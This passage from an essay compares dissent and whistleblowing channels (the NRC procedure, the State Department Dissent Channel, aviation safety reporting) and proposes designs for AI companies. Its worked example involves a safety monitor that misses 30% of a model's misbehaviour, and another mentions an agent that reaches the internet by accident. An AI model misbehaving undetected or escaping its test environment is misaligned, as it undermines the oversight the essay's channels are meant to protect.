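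The survey also found distrust of official channels. One respondent, in Koch's paraphrase, expected that using the official channel would bring subtle consequences rather than outright dismissal. A policy may do little about that fear. OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes isolating an employee or singling her out, but an employee would struggle to prove that a colleague had stopped inviting her to meetings because of a report. Every respondent wanted companies to publish their policies.

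These results are suggestive at best. AIWI sent a separate link for each company through its own contacts and also publicly asked for responses. It collected no names or contact details, which protects respondents but makes it hard to confirm that they all work where they say they do. The survey was still open when Koch described it in 2025, and he gave percentages without a sample size. If only 20 people had answered and 55% chose an answer, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three-quarters, even with a random sample.

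The sample wasn't random either. People who distrust their employer have more reason to answer a survey about whistleblowing, so the results may exaggerate distrust. But people in AIWI's network have probably thought about reporting more than most of their colleagues, so the results may understate how many employees don't know the policies. The figures are also out of date. Since the survey, Anthropic has published its policy, OpenAI has revised its own, and SB 53 has required companies to tell covered employees about their rights.

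A company could get a better answer by having an outside firm ask a random sample of its staff where they would report a dangerous test result and whether they would be willing to. Employees might still answer cautiously, but the company would know how they had been selected.

### What a low number of reports means

AIWI wants companies to publish how many reports they receive, but no leading AI company is known to do so regularly. AIWI says Anthropic has informally given METR some information about how staff use the company's reporting channel. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows that METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the evidence behind it.

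The number of reports depends on how many problems staff notice and what share they report. A company whose employees notice five problems and report them all receives five reports, and so does a company whose employees notice 50 and report one in ten. Someone who saw only the totals would think the two companies were equally safe.

Changes in the number of reports over time are just as easy to misread. Suppose the second company fixes many of its problems and wins its employees' trust, and a year later they notice 30 problems and report half of them. The company now receives 15 reports, three times as many as before, although it has become safer. A newspaper could report the increase under an alarming headline, and an executive who wanted to avoid that would have a reason to discourage employees from using the channel.

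To interpret the total number of reports, an outsider would need an estimate of how many problems staff had noticed but not reported. The company could ask employees in an anonymous survey whether they had seen a safety problem in the past year and whether they had told anyone. If 40 said they had seen one and the company had received five reports, most of the problems would be going unreported. The company would have to publish such results carefully, since a safety team may have only a few dozen members. If an annual report mentioned a single complaint about a particular launch, colleagues could work out who had made it.

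## Which channel designs lower the cost of dissent?

AI companies publish almost nothing about how their reporting channels work in practice. Formal channels are better documented among American nuclear regulators, diplomats and aviation workers, who have used them for decades. Five points are useful for comparing the designs: what a dissenter stands to lose by using the channel, how independent the decision-maker is, whether anyone must respond, how well the channel protects secrets, and how it is likely to fail.

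### The nuclear regulator's procedure

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants. An employee who disagrees with one of its established technical, legal or policy positions can file a differing professional opinion, or DPO. A separate process covers documents that are still in draft. Under the directive that the NRC (2023) now follows, a DPO goes through seven steps:

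1. The employee normally discusses the disagreement with managers. If that fails, she files a form that explains her objection, predicts what will happen if the agency rejects it and proposes alternatives.
2. A programme manager screens the form within 10 business days.
3. The manager may spend another 10 days trying to settle the matter informally.
4. The agency appoints a panel within 10 days, normally of three people, including one from a list she can supply. Nobody on it should have authority over her or, if possible, have helped to form the disputed position.
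5. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with her, investigates and reports within 75 days.
6. The head of the office that produced the disputed document, or a deputy, normally has 30 days to issue a decision with written reasons.
7. She then has 15 days to appeal, usually to the agency's top staff official, who aims to finish within 77 days.

Steps 2 to 6 add up to 135 business days, or 27 weeks, and an appeal can lengthen the process to about 45 weeks. Most of these limits are goals that officials can extend.

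The procedure makes dissent easier and less risky. The employee can prepare her case during working hours, and the panel should ignore her possible motives. If she wants to hide her identity, a manager can file for her. Her managers are not allowed to punish her or mark her down for taking part. But she still has to carry out the decision she opposed. Contractors can file a DPO but can't appeal.

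The panel is more independent than the head of the office, who makes the decision and may be defending a position the office produced. The panel's recommendations don't bind the head, so an employee who has lost a dispute gets new people to examine her evidence but not necessarily a new decision-maker.

Few people use the procedure. In *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, Lochbaum (2018), who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the agency, inferred from the numbering of published cases that staff file fewer than a dozen DPOs a year. Some cases take far longer than the current goals allow. In DPO-2008-001, officials were exchanging appeal papers in mid-2009, and the NRC (2010) released the file in June 2010.

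Published files are a poor basis for estimating a success rate, because employees choose whether to request publication and managers decide whether to agree. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal NRC review, collected more than 400 concerns about the agency's procedures for dissent. The agency's tracking data confirmed the complaints about delay but could not confirm or refute the others, which included doubts about the independence and quality of reviews.

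### Fear of retaliation at the NRC

In a 2015 survey of all NRC staff, 68% said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and 64% thought people could tell the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal. A fifth had heard of someone who had met a negative reaction in the past year for raising a differing view. These figures appear in an internal study of reprisal that Lochbaum obtained through a public-records request.

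The agency also surveyed people who had filed DPOs. In 2016 every respondent reported a negative consequence, but Lochbaum acknowledged that there might have been only one respondent. He added that more than one filer had told him privately that they gave that answer.

The study, which the NRC released with its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), concluded that fear of reprisal might be keeping staff from speaking up, but that the data did not conclusively show pervasive reprisal or a "chilled work environment". Lochbaum concluded that the NRC did have such an environment. Their conclusions differ more in how they label the numbers than in the numbers themselves, since the agency defines a chilling effect by what employees perceive, and a substantial minority perceived a risk.

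The study found only about five possible reports of reprisal in three years. This is consistent with a fifth of the staff having heard of a case, because hundreds of people can hear about the same one. According to the study, fear could also lead staff to take their concerns to Congress, interest groups or the media.

The agency added the informal settlement stage to its procedure in 2023. But the DPO process was still on the agenda when the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) brought former commissioners and staff together to discuss the agency's culture.

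### The State Department's guaranteed reply

The State Department's Dissent Channel grew partly out of a leak. In November 1970, more than 50 Foreign Service officers signed a letter opposing the invasion of Cambodia, which reached the press. President Nixon demanded their immediate dismissal, but they kept their jobs. The department set up the channel over the next two years, and its first instructions emphasised that dissent should stay "in-house", at least initially. According to Berndt and Holzer's *The State Department Dissent Channel*, the chair of the Open Forum, an association of younger officers, objected that nothing required the department to act on the dissent it received.

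The department's Policy Planning Staff has two working days to acknowledge a message and 30 to 60 working days to send a substantive reply, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). A diplomat can expect an answer much sooner than an NRC employee can. But the NRC has to re-examine the disputed position, normally through a panel, while the State Department can meet its obligation by explaining why the policy will stay the same.

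Diplomats sent an average of almost nine messages a year through the State Department's Dissent Channel between 1972 and 2017. The Congressional Research Service found that, judging by the few public messages, the channel seemed to rarely affect policy. Berndt and Holzer argue that messages do influence policy, sometimes years later, and that recent ones have led to new policies. Holzer used to oversee the channel, so she knows it well but has an interest in defending it. Outsiders can't check the claim about recent messages because those messages are classified.

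A guaranteed reply doesn't protect the sender's job. In 1974 Thomas Boyatt, who directed the State Department's Office of Cypriot Affairs, filed a dissent against Secretary of State Henry Kissinger's policy on Cyprus. He lost the post within days. Five months later he received a response that only acknowledged his message, according to an article from the Alicia Patterson Foundation.

Acting in a group gives dissenters some protection. According to the Centre for Public Impact's *The state of the State Department*, 51 people signed a dissent message about Syria, and more than a thousand signed one about an executive order on travel. A message from a thousand diplomats is hard to dismiss, though having so many signatories also makes it hard to keep confidential.

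### Why pilots report their own mistakes

Aviation workers use the Aviation Safety Reporting System to report hazards and mistakes, including their own. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots or suspend their licences, started the programme in 1975. It soon had the space agency NASA receive the reports, because it expected people to say more to an organisation that could not punish them.

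The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how NASA keeps reports confidential. NASA stamps the strip that identifies the sender, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. It also removes details that could identify anyone in the report. The FAA promises not to seek these identities or use the reports for enforcement, and says that NASA has never breached confidentiality. However, NASA passes on reports of crimes and accidents with the names attached.

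If the FAA learns about a violation some other way, the pilot can produce the receipt. The FAA may still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if four conditions hold:

- the violation was not deliberate
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years
- the pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation or of learning about it

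Immunity gives people a selfish reason to report. Suppose a pilot strays into restricted airspace and thinks there is a 10% chance that the FAA will find out and impose a suspension costing $20,000 in pay. Filing a report takes little time and removes an expected loss of $2,000. In the earlier formula, C is negative for this pilot because staying silent is riskier. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, confirms in *NASA ASRS Reports* that pilots often file to qualify for the waiver.

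| | NRC differing professional opinion | Dissent Channel | Aviation reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the dissenter | Working time allowed and reprisal banned, but many staff still fear it | Reprisal banned, but senders are identifiable | Often negative, because a report can prevent a penalty |
| Independence | Independent panel; the responsible office usually decides | The department answers criticism of its own policy | NASA is separate from the FAA |
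| Duty to answer | Written decision and an appeal | Substantive reply | A receipt, but no ruling |
| Protection of secrets | Restricted files, with possible publication later | Restricted distribution; some messages leak | Identifying details removed |
| Likely failure | The decision comes too late | A polite reply changes nothing | The FAA learns of a hazard but doesn't fix it |

### What fails to transfer

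Parts of the aviation system would suit AI companies. An engineer who misconfigures a test and accidentally lets an AI agent reach the internet is in much the same position as the pilot. If the company promised not to punish honest mistakes, it would hear about more of them, and an outside recipient of the reports could find patterns across several companies.

A government reporting channel that waives penalties and removes identifying details would do much less for a researcher who lost an argument over a launch than for someone who broke a rule. The researcher has no government penalty to waive. She fears dismissal, and the agency can't waive a punishment that her employer imposes. Removing her name may not hide her identity, and removing the details of the model would leave too little information for anyone to judge the launch.

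The nuclear procedure works better for technical disputes. A panel could check whether a monitor misses 30% of a model's misbehaviour, but expertise in monitoring doesn't qualify the panel to decide whether the risk is worth taking to keep up with a competitor. Disputes over strategy are most like diplomats' disagreements over foreign policy, for which the State Department promises only a reply.

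### Do more reports mean fewer lawsuits?

A company might still gain from a channel that staff use often, even if most reports aren't about strategy. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch examined more than a million internal reports at public American companies. The data came from NAVEX, whose reporting system Anthropic uses. Companies with more reports tended to face fewer lawsuits later and pay less to settle them.

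This is good evidence against treating many reports as a sign of a bad company, but it doesn't show that a company can prevent lawsuits by collecting more reports. For example, well-run companies might receive 20 reports per 1,000 employees and face one lawsuit each, because their managers welcome complaints and obey the law, while badly run companies receive five reports per 1,000 employees and face three lawsuits each. The companies with more reports would have fewer lawsuits even if nobody read the reports.

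Researchers can adjust for a company's size or industry, but the honesty of its managers is much harder to measure. A better test would introduce a new channel at randomly chosen offices first and compare them with offices that don't have it yet. The result might still not apply to AI safety, because the NAVEX reports cover all kinds of workplace misconduct and a lawsuit is a poor measure of whether a model was safe to release.

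### Designs proposed for AI companies

Several proposals would adapt parts of these systems or add new protections.

| Design | Cost to the dissenter | Independence | Duty to answer | Protection of secrets | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct line to independent directors | Moderate, since executives may guess who wrote | High if directors have their own experts | Only if the board sets one | Strong | Directors rely on executives for the facts |
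| Outside ombudsman | Low while the conversation is private | High, but without power to decide | To the dissenter only | Depends on a confidentiality agreement | Managers ignore the advice |
| Written rules for evaluator contact | Low within the rules | The evaluator is independent, but the company decides | None unless the rules add one | Strong if the limits are clear | The rules forbid the conversations that matter |
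| Legal defence fund | Lower after retaliation | Separate from the company | None | Lawyers must keep confidences | Help arrives after she has lost her job |
| Information escrow | Very low until reports match | Depends on the recipient | Only after a match | A third party has to store the reports safely | Nobody else files |

Of these designs, only a direct line to the board reaches people who can overrule the chief executive. Ganz and Koch recommend that the board, rather than executives or company lawyers, govern the internal channel, and that staff ideally be able to report to the board directly. At OpenAI, by contrast, the Compliance team decides whether a safety concern goes to the board committee. Directors would also need technical advice from someone other than the executive whose decision they were reviewing.

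An ombudsman is a neutral person who listens to complaints and tries to settle them but can't impose a decision. Harrison recommended one for the NRC after looking at those at NASA, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and Pfizer. An AI company could appoint someone from outside, bound by a confidentiality agreement. AIWI's Third Opinion service already does part of this job by letting insiders anonymously consult independent experts without revealing confidential information. The expert can say whether a 30% miss rate would normally be alarming but can't look at the test logs, so the service is better for deciding whether to worry than for settling a dispute.

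Written rules for evaluator contact would help staff who already talk to outsiders as part of their jobs. In a letter that thezvi quotes, the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October asked for such rules "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Useful rules would list the permitted contacts, subjects and messaging apps. They would also name someone who must answer questions about unclear cases in writing within a day, so that the company couldn't later deny giving permission. Under a similar NRC rule, an employee may discuss an open DPO in detail with the agency's advisory committees, even at a public meeting, if she coordinates with her managers and protects sensitive information.

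Clear rules can still be bad, such as a ban on discussing model architecture when the architecture is the suspected danger. Outside evaluators should therefore be able to see the rules and report how those rules limit their work.

Legal defence funds pay for lawyers, and AIWI offers grants for this. In the earlier budgets, legal fees made up 30% of the contractor's loss, 15% of the junior employee's and 7% of the senior researcher's. A fund that paid all the fees would still leave the junior employee $350,000 worse off, against savings of $80,000. But a fund could be worth more than the fees it covers, because someone who can't pay a lawyer at the start may never recover any of their other losses.

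Information escrow addresses the fear of being the only person to complain. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic described it in *Information Escrows* (2012). An employee deposits a report with a third party, who keeps it sealed until someone else files a matching one. The recipient gets both reports together, so neither employee has to be the first to come forward.

Suppose five people have seen a worrying test result, and each decides independently whether to report it. If each has a 5% chance of reporting it alone, there is a 23% chance that at least one will. If escrow makes each of them 30% likely to file and two reports are enough, the chance of a match is 47%. With only two witnesses, that chance falls to 9%, slightly less than the 10% chance that at least one would report it without escrow. Escrow therefore works best for problems that many people can see, but the most sensitive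 AI projects may involve very few people.

AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report* suggests testing a random sample of staff on their reporting options and requiring 90% of those tested to answer at least 80% of the questions correctly. This would be a better check of whether staff know about their channels than training attendance records.

### One dispute, three designs

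Suppose a company plans to release a model in ten days. The researcher has told the executive that the monitor misses 30% of the model's misbehaviour, and he has approved the release anyway. The table shows how her objection would proceed under each of three channels: a copy of the NRC's procedure, a direct line to the board and written rules that let her contact an evaluator. The timings for the last two are assumptions.

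| Day | NRC-style review | Direct line to independent directors | Permitted contact with an evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | She files a form | She writes to the board's safety committee | She sends her results to the evaluator |
| 2 | Screening begins | A director asks the executive for his reasons | The evaluator starts repeating the test |
| 6 | Screening continues | The committee hears both sides and either delays the release or gives written reasons for allowing it | The evaluator confirms the 30% and tells the company |
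| 10 | The release goes ahead | The committee's decision takes effect | The release goes ahead unless the executive or the board acts |
| Afterwards | The panel reports in week 21, and a decision follows by week 27 | She can ask the committee to review what happened | The evaluator publishes the result if its contract allows |

The NRC-style review doesn't finish before the release because screening alone can take ten business days. The NRC asks officials to act on urgent safety problems without waiting for the panel, but leaves the action to their judgement. A late review could still lead the company to improve the monitor or withdraw the model, but the company can't take back model weights it has already published.

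The evaluator helps most if the executive doubts the 30% figure. If he accepts it and thinks the risk is worth taking, a second test adds nothing. The directors can overrule him, but they may not know whether 30% is dangerous. The two designs therefore work better together, with the evaluator checking the facts by day 6 and the directors deciding by day 8.

The company could also delay a release automatically whenever someone objects, but 20 objections a year, each causing a separate five-day delay, would add up to 100 days. If a director instead reviewed each objection quickly and ordered a delay for one in five, the company would lose 20 days. The director would sometimes choose wrongly, but staff who objected would have a chance of being heard before the release.

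### Do channels just absorb dissent?

A channel can also serve a company by keeping its critics quiet. A researcher who waits 27 weeks for a panel may wait until it is too late for a journalist or legislator to help her. In the formula, the channel would have raised her estimate of s, the chance of changing the decision from inside, but not s itself.

There is some evidence for this worry. The State Department wanted dissent to stay in-house, and the public messages seem to have changed little. Senior NRC managers and others Harrison interviewed largely agreed that, in theory, the agency would keep its procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it valued giving staff a formal hearing. That reason may be sincere, but a company that only wanted to calm its staff could give the same reason.

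Defenders of these channels can reply that deadlines, written reasons and an outside appeal reveal when a company is absorbing dissent. The NRC's experience partly supports them. Because the agency had recorded the dates of reviews, Harrison could confirm that they were late, but he had no comparable data on whether they were fair. A company can meet every deadline and still reject every objection without considering it properly.

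Written reasons make that harder, because someone else can compare them with the evidence. They also seem to matter to staff. According to Harrison's review, the FDA requires a memo from any decision-maker who rejects a recommendation, and its survey results improved after it made differing opinions much more visible. But the review only briefly summarizes an earlier comparison, and other changes could have improved the results.

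An outside appeal is the least tested of the three safeguards, since appeals at the NRC stay within the agency. Outsiders learned about NRC staff's fears partly because Lochbaum could use a public-records law, and he got one unredacted page only because someone leaked it. No such law gives the public access to an AI company's files. Someone outside management, such as an evaluator with permission to publish, would need to read the company's written reasons.

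Totals alone don't show whether a channel works. If a company rejected all 40 objections it received in a year, the objections might have been weak or the executives might not have listened. An evaluator could read ten randomly chosen files and publish how often the company's written reasons addressed the evidence. If they did so in only three, the company would have trouble claiming that the channel worked, even if it had answered every objection on time.
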